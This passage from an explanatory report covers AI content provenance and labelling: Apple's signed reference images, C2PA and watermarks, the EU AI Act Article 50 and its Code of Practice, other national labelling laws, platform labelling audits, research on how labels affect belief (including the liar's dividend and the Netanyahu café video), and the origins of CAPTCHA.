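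| Platforms | LinkedIn, TikTok, YouTube | Each shows only some of the information |

Apple is the most important company missing from the list of phone makers. In September 2026 it introduced its own system, Apple Reference Image, on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. The photographer switches the camera into a special mode, in which the sensor signs the raw pixels before the phone's software can alter them. If the photographer later wants a viewable version, the phone sends the signed data to Apple's servers, which check the signature, do the minimum processing needed and sign the result. Viewers can then compare this reference image with the edited photograph.

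This design would probably have stopped Horshack's attack, because a picture loaded from a memory card would have no signature from the sensor. It may not stop someone from photographing a screen. Apple also runs a private AI check for signs of fraud in the sensor data, but Gregory (2026) points out in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that Apple does not say in its technical paper whether this check looks for pictures of screens.

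Apple's dates are also stronger. An ordinary C2PA time stamp shows that a file existed by a certain time, but the picture could be years older. An iPhone collects a signed time token from Apple every 15 minutes on average and puts the latest one into the picture's signed data. It gets another token afterwards. If the first token dates from 2:00 and the second from 2:20, the phone took the picture between those times.

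The main drawback is limited reach, because the photographer has to choose the special mode in advance and only the newest expensive iPhones have it. At launch, the feature was unavailable in China, and iPhones in the EU could not capture reference images, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026). Apple planned to add SynthID marks to most edited images later in 2026.

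### Joining a record to a watermark

A signed record can describe an edit far more precisely than a watermark can, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out, but it is easier to lose. A company can apply both, as Google and OpenAI do to their images, so a checker has two chances of finding something.

The company can also link the record to a watermark by storing a copy of the record in a database and hiding a matching identification number in the picture. If a platform strips the record, a checking tool reads the number and fetches the stored copy. C2PA calls this a durable Content Credential.

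Young and colleagues examined what could happen to a file that had a record, a watermark and a stored fingerprint (a code that stays similar when a picture changes slightly). Of the 60 possible combinations of results, 20 gave high confidence. In all 20, either the attached record was valid or the watermark led to a stored record whose hash matched the file exactly.

Requiring an exact match is a serious restriction, because a picture that has lost its record passes only if the platform left the picture itself unchanged, and platforms very often resize pictures. The watermark on a resized picture still leads to the old record, perhaps with a small copy of the original picture for comparison. Young and colleagues would generally give these weaker matches only to investigators, because the public might trust them too much.

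Linking also helps when a real photograph has a watermark only because an AI tool made a harmless edit. The full record can include the original and mark the area that changed, so a viewer can see that the AI removed a crumb from the counter and did not change the kettle.

As with text watermarks, a checking tool may have to query every company's service in turn. IPTC describes a possible fix, in which a second, open watermark identifies the service to query.

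### People without records

As signed photographs become more common, unsigned ones may look more suspicious. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pictures from a protest are real and 100 are fake, and no fake has a valid camera record. If 5% of the real pictures have one, 955 pictures have none, and 10.5% of those are fake, barely more than the 10% among all the pictures. If 80% of the real pictures have one, only 280 have none, and 36% of those are fake. An unsigned picture from a witness with an old phone would then look over three times as likely to be fake, even though the witness did nothing differently.

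IPTC welcomes part of this change and hopes that a missing record will eventually be a sign that content might not be trustworthy. Young and colleagues are more worried that people will use missing records to discredit authentic pictures, such as a citizen's recording of human rights abuses. Their worry seems better founded while platforms remove records from files, because the photographer may have included a record that the platform then removed.

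Some of these witnesses may also have good reason to avoid a record, since one that gives the time, place and camera could help a government find the person who filmed its police. WITNESS (2022), a human rights group that works with video, warned that C2PA raised privacy, security and access concerns for the people most at risk. The World Privacy Forum notes that the standard is designed to let many systems automatically exchange data about content and its creators.

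IPTC replies that nobody has to enter identifying details and that the standard allows people to redact them, though it admits that few tools handle redaction well yet. For now, it advises publishers to remove the whole record and sign the picture again with only the facts they will vouch for. This protects the source, but readers can no longer check the camera's signature and have to trust the publisher. The source also has to find a publisher willing to accept the picture.

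Apple's system suggests that Paul Reinitz, a consultant quoted by IPTC, goes too far when he argues that nobody can have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity. Every reference image has the same Apple signature, which can show that a real iPhone sensor captured the picture without showing whose iPhone it was. Apple says an outsider can't tell whether two of these images came from the same phone. Gregory, who has worked on these problems at WITNESS for more than a decade, praises this separation of trust from identity. But the anonymity depends on Apple's servers working as the company describes, as developers objected in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

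## Laws and platform rules that require labels

Until 2026, AI companies largely decided whether to mark their output, and platforms decided whether to show the marks. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on August 2, 2026, requires machine-readable marks and visible labels. Different parties must provide the marks and the labels, and the social media platform where people come across the content generally doesn't have to provide either.

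### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Providers are the companies that develop an AI system and offer it under their own name. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page requires them to ensure that the system's audio, images, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or ...". Providers must also design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. For AI agents, the Commission's guidelines add a duty to disclose whom the agent is acting for, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a comparison of the rules by the law firm Orrick.

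Deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional activity, must label deepfakes so that viewers know about them. The European Commission defines deepfakes as images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) gives examples from the Commission's draft guidelines. A cloned voice or a picture of a real politician in an invented situation would probably count, while a talking animal or a colour-corrected photograph generally would not.

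The rule for text is much narrower. Deployers have to label AI text only if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, so ordinary marketing isn't automatically covered. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the Commission has in mind topics such as politics, public services, justice, health, consumer safety, and economic or scientific developments open to public debate.

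Even on these topics, no label is required if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and somebody holds legal responsibility for publishing it. A grammar check is not enough. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* warns that the exception also ends if an AI makes material changes after the reviewer has signed off. A newspaper could therefore publish an unlabelled article written entirely by a chatbot, as long as an editor had reviewed it properly. A missing label may mean that an editor took responsibility for the text, but it is not evidence that a human wrote it.

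Much of the kettle listing would also fall outside Article 50. The buyer who has a chatbot write her review is acting privately, so she is not a deployer, and a kettle review is unlikely to count as public-interest text. A seller who generates a realistic photograph of the kettle on a kitchen counter is more likely to have to label it, because the seller is a business and the definition of a deepfake covers objects as well as people. The shopping site generally has no duty to label the review or the photograph, since the draft guidelines don't treat companies that only host other people's content as deployers.

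Deployers' duties and the marking duty for new AI systems began on August 2. Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026, to start marking their output. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, according to *Safer and more transparent AI*, a page by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). National authorities do most of the enforcement, and the Commission's AI Office handles the systems it supervises.

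### The Code of Practice

Article 50 doesn't name a technique. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on June 10, 2026. A company that signs the Code can rely on it to show that it complies with the law. Other companies must convince the authorities that their own measures are adequate.

Signatories must normally mark images, audio and video with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. IPTC points out that C2PA is the only technology that fits the Code's description of the metadata, although the Code never names it. Text copied out of a chat window can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Texts under 200 tokens (about 150 words) don't need a watermark, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

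According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, a co-chair of the drafting, justified this threshold by saying that watermarking harms the quality of only very short texts. But in Nemecek and colleagues' tests, SynthID-Text's simplest detector missed most watermarked passages just above the threshold. So a four-sentence kettle review doesn't need a watermark, and the shortest texts that do need one may often pass as unmarked.

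Signatories must also offer a detector for their own marks. It must be free, although small providers may charge heavy users. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups get unlimited access. As an exception, companies may restrict detectors for text watermarks to verified users, so the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI place on theirs appear to be compatible with the Code.

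By February 2, 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, so that nobody has to try each company's tool in turn. Freshfields lists the options:

- a standard interface that sends each query to the right detector
- a public signpost in the file that names the detector to use
- a shared detector run by a group of signatories
- any other solution that works about as well

The Code's section for deployers covers visible labels, which people must be able to see when they first encounter the content, without clicking on anything. The EU provides three optional icons, and in user tests in several countries, versions with a word such as "modified" did significantly better than versions without one. An early draft required deployers to distinguish "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content, but the final Code dropped this requirement. Detector companies also disagree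 on where to draw that line.

The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories by November 18, of which 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed only as providers. The deployers are mostly small firms, advertising agencies and publishers, along with a few larger organizations such as Lufthansa, Getty Images and the National Bank of Romania. X and its AI company xAI, TikTok, Amazon, Apple, Adobe and Midjourney signed neither section. The law still applies to them, and their absence is weak evidence about what they do in practice, since Adobe's AI tools already support C2PA.

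A test in August suggests that providers were far from ready to comply. The publication Indicator and WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 large providers of image, video and audio tools (*AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*). Seven did not appear to have one, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image made by its company's generator. The EU rules still gave companies with existing products almost four months to comply. A missing detector was a more immediate problem in California, where a similar law had taken effect on the same day without a transition period.

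### California, China and India

California's AI Transparency Act applies to generative AI systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. According to Barnes & Thornburg, it covers images, video and audio but not text, and the penalty is $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. A violation that lasted a month would cost about $150,000, a small sum for a large AI company. The EU's fine of 3% of turnover would be €30 million for a company with a turnover of €1 billion.

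*Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (Edwards, 2026) reports that from 2027 California will also require large platforms to stop removing marks from the content they host, as far as technically feasible. The EU's Code, by contrast, only encourages platforms to keep signed records. In The Washington Post's 2025 test, all eight platforms removed the signed record from an AI video.

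China and India had already given platforms more responsibility for labelling. Paul Friedl notes in *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that China gives marking and labelling duties to AI providers, platforms and users, while India's rules focus on intermediaries, which host or pass on other people's content. China's labelling measures took effect on September 1, 2025, and India's amended IT rules on February 20, 2026.

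| Law | Who must act | Content | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers (marks) | Audio, images, video, text | August 2, 2026; December 2 for existing systems |
| | Deployers (labels) | Deepfakes, some public-interest text | August 2, 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large AI providers; large platforms from 2027 | Images, video, audio | August 2, 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | Providers, platforms, users | Text, images, audio, video | September 1, 2025 |
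| India's amended IT rules | Platforms and other intermediaries | Images, video, audio | February 20, 2026 |

Who the law requires to act matters most when someone uploads an unmarked fake. A law aimed at providers has little effect at that point, and the uploader is the person least likely to add a label, so only the platform could still act. In the EU, the largest platforms have a separate duty under the Digital Services Act to reduce systemic risks. The Code suggests that offering people the EU icon as they upload may help platforms meet that duty, but Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) says it is unclear whether this would protect them from enforcement over deepfakes.

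### How a platform decides what to label

If somebody uploads an AI video of a missile strike, the simplest evidence that it is AI-generated is the uploader's own declaration. YouTube, Meta and TikTok all ask for one. This takes the platform almost no work and applies to any generator, but the platform has to trust the uploader.

Without a declaration, the platform can read the file's metadata, but this works only if the generator and the platform use the same format. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* describes a case where the formats didn't match. Meta's AI tool writes a standard IPTC tag into its images, and Instagram recognised some of them as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. The platform can also look for a watermark if it has the detector from the company that generated the content.

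A classifier can work on files with no marks, but it produces false positives, as other detectors do, and the platform displays these errors publicly next to the creator's name. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) reports that automatic systems on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Substack have wrongly flagged a lot of work by people who pride themselves on not using AI.

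Platforms can also let users attach notes to misleading posts. This brings in human judgement but probably misses most of them. In September 2026, Indicator reported that crowdsourced fact-checking on Instagram had covered 3% of the false posts debunked by one fact-checking website.

The large platforms combine these methods differently:

- **Meta** adds an "AI info" badge when it detects AI use, with the cautious wording that content "may have been modified with AI". EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps* describes a further label, which creators can choose to put on their whole profile.
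- **YouTube** asks creators to declare realistic AI content. In 2026 it also began labelling AI videos automatically, as Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, notes.
- **TikTok** combines creators' declarations with labels that it adds after reading C2PA records.
- **X** has a rule with a financial penalty, but only for one kind of content.

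X announced its rule on March 3, 2026, days after the United States and Israel began airstrikes on Iran. According to 404 Media (2026), an account that posts an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing it loses its share of advertising revenue for 90 days. A second violation makes the loss permanent. X acts when users attach a Community Note or when it finds metadata or other signs of AI generation. The account can keep posting, and the rule doesn't cover still images or any subject other than war.

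### How many AI posts get a label

TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, according to *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), a guide by the marketing company Billo. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many AI items TikTok missed. Auditors have tried to find out by searching platforms for AI posts or by uploading their own.

| Audit | Sample | Share with a label |
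|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, 2025 | TikTok search results containing AI images | About half |
| | 13 such posts on Instagram | 23% |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 uploads to five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 (more than 200 AI images and videos) | LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each |
| | YouTube | About half |
| | TikTok | About a third |
| | Instagram, 105 images | 14% |

In the October audit, Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos from its in-app tool. By March, every platform except Instagram had improved, and Google was adding C2PA records more consistently. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models.

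The March percentages depend heavily on the mix of generators Indicator used, which came from Google, Meta and OpenAI. If Indicator had used all three companies' tools equally, a platform that labelled everything from two of them and nothing from the third would score 67%. A figure like LinkedIn's could therefore mean that the platform can't read one company's metadata, which would be fairly easy to fix, rather than that each AI image has a two-in-three chance of getting a label. Indicator found that the failures were systematic and depended on the generator, the upload device and the platform.

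These audits probably overstate how often platforms label deceptive content. The March files came from three well-known companies' tools, and all three companies have promised to make their output identifiable, but someone planning to deceive can choose a different tool. The uploads were also all AI-generated, so the audits couldn't measure how often platforms wrongly label human content as AI. Both Indicator audits came before Article 50 applied, so they can't show whether the law has helped.

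### Honest and deceptive uploaders

A rule that relies on people to declare their use of AI mostly reaches those who had no plan to deceive anyone. Suppose 900 of 1,000 AI posts are harmless and 100 are meant to mislead, and 80% of the harmless posters declare their use of AI but only 5% of the deceptive ones do. The platform then labels 725 posts, or 72.5%, which is higher than any result in Indicator's audits, but 95 of the 100 deceptive posts have no label. If every harmless poster complied, the overall rate would rise to 90.5%, but those 95 posts would still be unlabeled.

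Even honest creators have a reason not to label AI-generated content. Uuk's newsletter cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know content is AI-generated.

Automatic marks help because they don't rely on people to disclose that they used AI. A picture posted straight from ChatGPT may get a label even if the person posting it means to deceive. But Edwards, an expert in internet law, expects the same division to reappear, with ordinary people accepting the marks and unscrupulous people evading them. Edwards compares this to the "hopeless history" of mandatory labels for spam. By late August, the developer Guillaume Meyer had released a tool that he says removes the watermark from Claude's text. Meyer says he objects to how the watermark works and doesn't want to help anyone commit fraud, but fraudsters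 could use the tool too.

Article 50 does not prohibit such a tool, because its marking duties apply only to providers. Companies that sign the Code promise not to market tools for defeating marks, according to Bristows' *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, but Meyer hasn't signed it. Signatories must also forbid users to remove marks, which may give them a claim for breach of contract. Edwards doubts that Anthropic would want the publicity of suing. She also thinks the tool doesn't put Anthropic in breach of the law, since Article 50 requires marks to be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible".

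Friedl argues that the Code pays too little attention to malicious users. It makes image, audio and video detectors public by default, so an attacker can test a fake against them, and it leaves forensic detectors, which need no marks, optional. Friedl wants large providers to share responsibility for building forensic detectors because they know their own models best. He is right that marks alone can't detect an unmarked fake. But the Code's drafters left forensic detectors optional because they considered them too immature, and the false alarms over authentic war photographs in NewsGuard's test partly support that view. If platforms automatically labeled images based on such results, they would discredit some of the real photographs that viewers most need to trust.

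X's rule is the only one of these measures that makes concealment expensive, at least for accounts that post for money. 404 Media describes a fake video of missiles hitting Jerusalem, shared thousands of times, from an account eligible for payments. Its owner could now lose those payments by leaving out the label. Accounts that spread war propaganda for a government or a cause may not need the advertising revenue, and the rule changes very little for those that don't.

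## What readers infer from labels, missing labels and doubt

Labelling rules determine who must attach a label, but a label helps only if readers draw the right conclusion from it. An "AI-generated" label on the kettle review answers the first question, whether an AI made the content. Most readers care more about the fifth question, whether the content is true, and in experiments many treat the label as an answer to that question too.

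### Belief in labelled content

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. Participants assumed the label meant that an AI had done all the work by itself, not that the headline was false.

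Labeling a whole article as AI-generated seems to have only a small effect on how accurate readers think it is. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated it. These readers rated it 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. They were also less interested in learning about the policy, but no less likely to support it. The survey was in mid-2024, when only 7% of the British public used ChatGPT every week. The label had less effect on people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so it may matter less as the technology becomes familiar.

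In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, before and after reading a message in favour of it written by GPT-4o. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The average increase differed by only 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) between readers told that the message came from an "expert AI model" and readers who saw no label. About 95% of those shown the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result.

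Gallegos and colleagues also found no drop in perceived accuracy, which conflicts with the British result. The word "expert" may explain the difference, since it could reassure readers as much as "AI" worries them. The two studies agree on persuasion, so a campaign could label its AI-written messages as the law requires and lose little of their influence. However, the four messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, and Gallegos and colleagues expect a label to weaken an AI message more if it imitates a personal story.

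Pictures are a different case, because a false post often presents its picture as evidence. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) found that labels lowered belief in posts with AI-generated images. But all the posts were misleading, so the experiment couldn't measure how labels affect belief in true posts.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) filled this gap in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, with 1,354 participants from the EU and the United States. Each participant judged 24 social media posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim and a human-made or AI-generated image. The researchers could not find enough true posts with AI images, so they rewrote the captions of false ones to make them true. For example, they paired an AI-generated picture of Lady Gaga with the correct news that she would appear in the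 second season of *Wednesday*.

Participants rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the images were labeled and 82.1% of the time when they weren't. They also wrongly rejected more true claims when the accompanying AI images were labeled. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same side effect for political news posts, in two experiments with 11,044 people.

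Studies disagree about how labels affect belief. In *It Works When It Works*, labels on political images made people think humans had been less involved in creating them, even when no AI had been used, but did not change how true people thought the images were. Lin and Zhang had 433 people rate posts about food safety and disease in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo. A label made correct posts less credible and, as ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* reports, made false ones more credible, which is worse than making readers doubt both. Some readers may regard machines as objective about scientific facts, but that would not explain why the label made correct posts less credible. Until someone repeats the experiment, the gain for false posts is best treated as an exception.

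Warning viewers that a video is fake doesn't fully stop it from influencing them. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* reports three experiments, with 673 people in total, in which a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing still influenced viewers who had been warned about it.

### Belief in content without a label

In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues described the "implied truth effect". When a platform attaches warnings to some false stories, readers trust the remaining stories more because they assume those have passed a fact-check. AI labels could have a similar effect, since platforms miss many AI posts.

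Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, mostly about politics, and asked whether the pictured events had really happened. Six of the images were AI-made. Depending on the group, three of those six had an "AI-generated" label, a "Misleading" label or no label. Either label lowered belief in the labelled image by about 0.27 standard deviations. Belief in the unlabelled images rose by about a fifth as much. That rise would move a typical answer from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

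*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found a total effect close to zero and attributes this to two reactions that roughly cancelled out. Seeing labels on some images made later, unlabelled AI images look more authentic, but it also made people more suspicious in general. The balance could easily differ between platforms, which may be why the studies disagree.

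Readers are justified in trusting an unlabelled picture a little more, because a missing label, like a missing watermark, is weak evidence that a human made it. TikTok labelled about a third of AI-made content in Indicator's March audit. At that rate, if 10% of a platform's images are AI-made, 6.9% of its unlabelled images are AI-made.

Readers can wrongly infer that a claim is true because the content is human-made. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed one group a label on every AI image, so any picture without one was certain to be human-made. Another group saw some labels in the wrong places. Together, these two groups believed more false claims accompanied by human-made pictures than a control group that saw no labels. More complete labelling would not prevent this error and might encourage it, because an old photograph with a false caption will never qualify for an AI label. On the shopping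 site, the seller's friend would benefit in the same way, because his invented review would have no label.

### The liar's dividend

The law professors Chesney and Citron argued in 2019 that deepfakes could help people caught on authentic recordings. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, such a person can call the recording a fake and hope that enough people are unsure. Chesney and Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend.

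*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the argument to international criminal courts. A commander confronted with a video of himself giving an unlawful order may claim that somebody cloned the audio. The claim can help him even if the judges don't believe it, because the prosecution may still have to spend time and money proving that the file is authentic.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reported the first experimental tests of the idea, conducted with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read a report or watched a video of a real insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians. In the main experiments, some then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a denial, invented by the researchers, claiming that the story was false or the video was a deepfake.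 One version of the denial stressed how hard it is to know what is real, and the other blamed political opponents.

After a text report, the first version raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21, averaged over several experiments. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. After a video report, three of four tests found no benefit. In the fourth, from November 2022, the version that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

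The text and video results are not fully comparable. Schiff and colleagues point out that the politician only had to deny the text report, but had to claim that someone had deliberately faked the video, which may be harder to believe. It is also unclear how much of the dividend depends on deepfakes or fake news. In a separate experiment with text reports, claiming misinformation raised support by only 0.06 standard deviations more than a plain denial, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

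The finding about video is four years old, and viewers have since had good reason to become more suspicious. Even between the two video experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. The later experiment produced the only positive result for video, but Schiff and colleagues note that it took place just after an election, when people may have been more partisan.

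Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that falsely calling a real video a deepfake greatly benefited the politicians shown in it. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech and told them the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

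Much of this gap may come from the apology, which confirms the embarrassing story. In the statistical analysis, a stronger belief that the video was manipulated accounts for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference. Schiff and colleagues compared the video denials with silence, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Still, the deepfake claim clearly made people doubt a real video. For one of the politicians, the average answer was close to "undecided" even among participants who had just read his apology.

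Video may therefore no longer protect against false denials as well as it did in 2022. Viewers in Shykula and colleagues' 2026 experiment called 24% of real clips fake without any politician prompting them. But there is little evidence that claiming a video is a deepfake now works better than staying silent. The most useful test would be to repeat Schiff and colleagues' video experiment with people who have seen what current video generators can do.

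A dispute before a British by-election in June 2026 involved both a faked picture and a false denial that another was real. A picture showed Reform UK campaigners beside a man whose banner said he would rather vote for the sex abuser Jimmy Savile than for Labour. Lee Anderson, a Reform MP, shared a version in which the banner showed Reform's candidate, and called it the original. According to Full Fact's *Row over 'Jimmy Savile' banner images in Makerfield by-election* (2026), a forensics expert concluded that AI had altered Anderson's version. Full Fact found no evidence of editing in the other picture but couldn't verify it directly. The best evidence that it was real was an apology from a councillor who appeared in it. Anderson deleted his post within hours and may have believed what he wrote, but a false denial can help a party even when the person spreading it is sincere.

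### The Netanyahu café video

Doubt can also hurt people who are telling the truth. During the war with Iran in March 2026, rumours spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between March 9 and 17, according to *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026).

Netanyahu gave a televised briefing on March 12. Social media users picked out a blurry frame in which he seemed to have six fingers on one hand, and concluded that the video was AI-generated. Chowdhury (2026) explains in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* that the apparent sixth finger was the edge of his palm. But Grok, the chatbot built into X, told users that the extra finger was a classic sign of AI.

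On March 15 Netanyahu posted a video from a café near Jerusalem, in which he ordered coffee and showed five fingers on each hand. Someone ran it through the detector Hive, which gave a 96.9% probability that it was AI-generated. IBTimes UK's *They Say I'm What?* quotes a post on X that turned this probability into a claim that the video "was 96.9% created with AI and is not real". Other users cited the score as proof that Netanyahu was dead.

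Blachez and colleagues think Hive reacted to a filter or light edit that had blurred the background. Experts who examined the video for WITNESS suggested the cause was a phone's portrait mode, which also blurs backgrounds. Either explanation would fit NewsGuard's audit, in which Hive flagged some lightly edited photographs but no untouched ones.

Even a well-calibrated score would not have justified the conclusion, because of the base rate. If only one in a hundred videos on a prime minister's official account is wholly AI-generated, a score of 96.9% that assumes half of all videos are AI-generated corresponds to a probability of about 24%. Tal Hagin, an analyst who spoke to Chowdhury, similarly argues that showing a government account posted a fake takes far more evidence than showing a random TikTok video is fake.

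The best evidence that the video was real came from outside the video file. The café posted its own pictures of the visit, and Tuquero matched the interior to a video from September 2025. The News' *Netanyahu shares video from cafe to dispel death rumours* reports that Reuters used the café's posts to confirm the date. Three expert teams working with WITNESS found no significant evidence of AI manipulation. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results but established that a screen in the shop showed a date in 2026, not 2024 as sceptics had claimed.

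None of this ended the argument online. Grok called the café video a deepfake too. When Netanyahu posted another video the next day, users noticed that his ring seemed to vanish in some frames, probably because of compression, and a Community Note on X called the footage fake. Under X's rule on AI war videos, a mistaken note could cost someone advertising revenue for posting authentic footage.

Chowdhury concludes that people online had already made up their minds, but nobody measured how many believed the rumour, and those who accepted the video had little reason to post about it. Many doubters may also have cared more about politics than about visual evidence. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed replies to a fake recording of Sudan's General al-Burhan. Most commenters distrusted the post, but only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI. They mostly judged the recording by its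 source and by whether the story fitted their political views.

### Scepticism and discernment

Scepticism is a general tendency to disbelieve, while discernment is the ability to tell true items from false ones. A simple measure of discernment is the share of true items people believe minus the share of false items they believe. A warning improves discernment only if belief in false items falls more than belief in true ones.

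Suppose readers believe 70% of true posts and 40% of false ones. The table compares a warning that lowers both figures by 15 percentage points with a better one that lowers belief in true posts by only 5.

| | True posts believed | False posts believed | Difference | Judgements that are right if half of posts are false | Judgements that are right if one in ten is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
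| No warning | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 65% | 69% |
| General warning | 55% | 25% | 30 points | 65% | 57% |
| Better warning | 65% | 25% | 40 points | 70% | 66% |

The general warning doesn't change how well readers tell true posts from false ones. If half of the posts are false, readers make as many mistakes as before, but more of those mistakes come from rejecting true posts. If only one post in ten is false, even the better warning slightly increases mistakes, because readers see so many more true posts than false ones. The better warning reduces mistakes only when more than a quarter of the posts are false. It could still be worthwhile below that level if believing a false post does much more harm than doubting a true one, as with a fake evacuation order.

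In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, AI labels did not bring the improvement in discernment that lawmakers hope for. The sensitivity score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For an unbiased judge who saw equal numbers of true and false posts, this would be a drop from about 59% correct to 58%. The difference is small and only just statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that labels do harm. About 76% of participants who saw the labels still wanted them on real platforms.

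In two studies reviewed by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, warnings about deepfakes made viewers more suspicious of both real and fake videos. Hoes and colleagues tested three ways of countering misinformation and found that all of them lowered belief in false information but also made people more suspicious of authentic information. This is a problem because people already tend to be too sceptical. A meta-analysis of 67 papers by Pfänder and Altay found that people were more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news.

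Warnings on specific false claims have a better record, according to a review by Martel and Rand. This is unsurprising, because a fact-checker has already judged whether the claim is true, while an AI label involves no such judgement. But fact-checking takes time, and a platform can check only a small share of its posts.

Training seems to help people recognise AI text only a little, and tips about visual flaws can go out of date or mislead. Counting fingers was once a reasonable way to spot an AI picture, but in March 2026 it led people to reject a real video. Sam Gregory of WITNESS told Chowdhury that journalists should instead teach their audiences how compression distorts real footage and how detectors fail. This advice at least addresses the right error, because it gives people reasons to trust some images they would otherwise reject.

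## Puzzles, phone numbers, documents and face scans

A site can also test whoever is behind the account instead of the content. These checks address the third question about the kettle review, whether a human operates the account. A few also help with the fourth, whether the same person runs thirty others. They range from checks that take a few seconds to ones that require a passport and a video of the user's face.

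### The original idea of a CAPTCHA

*CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) defined a CAPTCHA as a program that sets and grades puzzles that most humans can solve and current software can't. One of its examples was a 1999 online poll about the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs that voted thousands of times. Those two universities got about 21,000 votes each, and every other school got fewer than 1,000.

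The puzzles relied on an AI problem that researchers agreed was hard, such as reading distorted text. Von Ahn and colleagues called this a win-win because a CAPTCHA keeps bots out until somebody breaks it, and whoever breaks it has solved a useful problem. They also noted that many AI researchers expected software to solve all such problems eventually.

A site can distinguish people from programs even if people are only slightly better at its puzzles, because it can set several. If people pass 90% of the time and a program passes 10%, requiring a visitor to pass both of two puzzles admits 81% of people and 1% of programs. Requiring a certain number of passes in a longer series can reduce both kinds of error. But once software is better than people at the puzzles, each extra one makes the test worse.

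### From distorted letters to background scores

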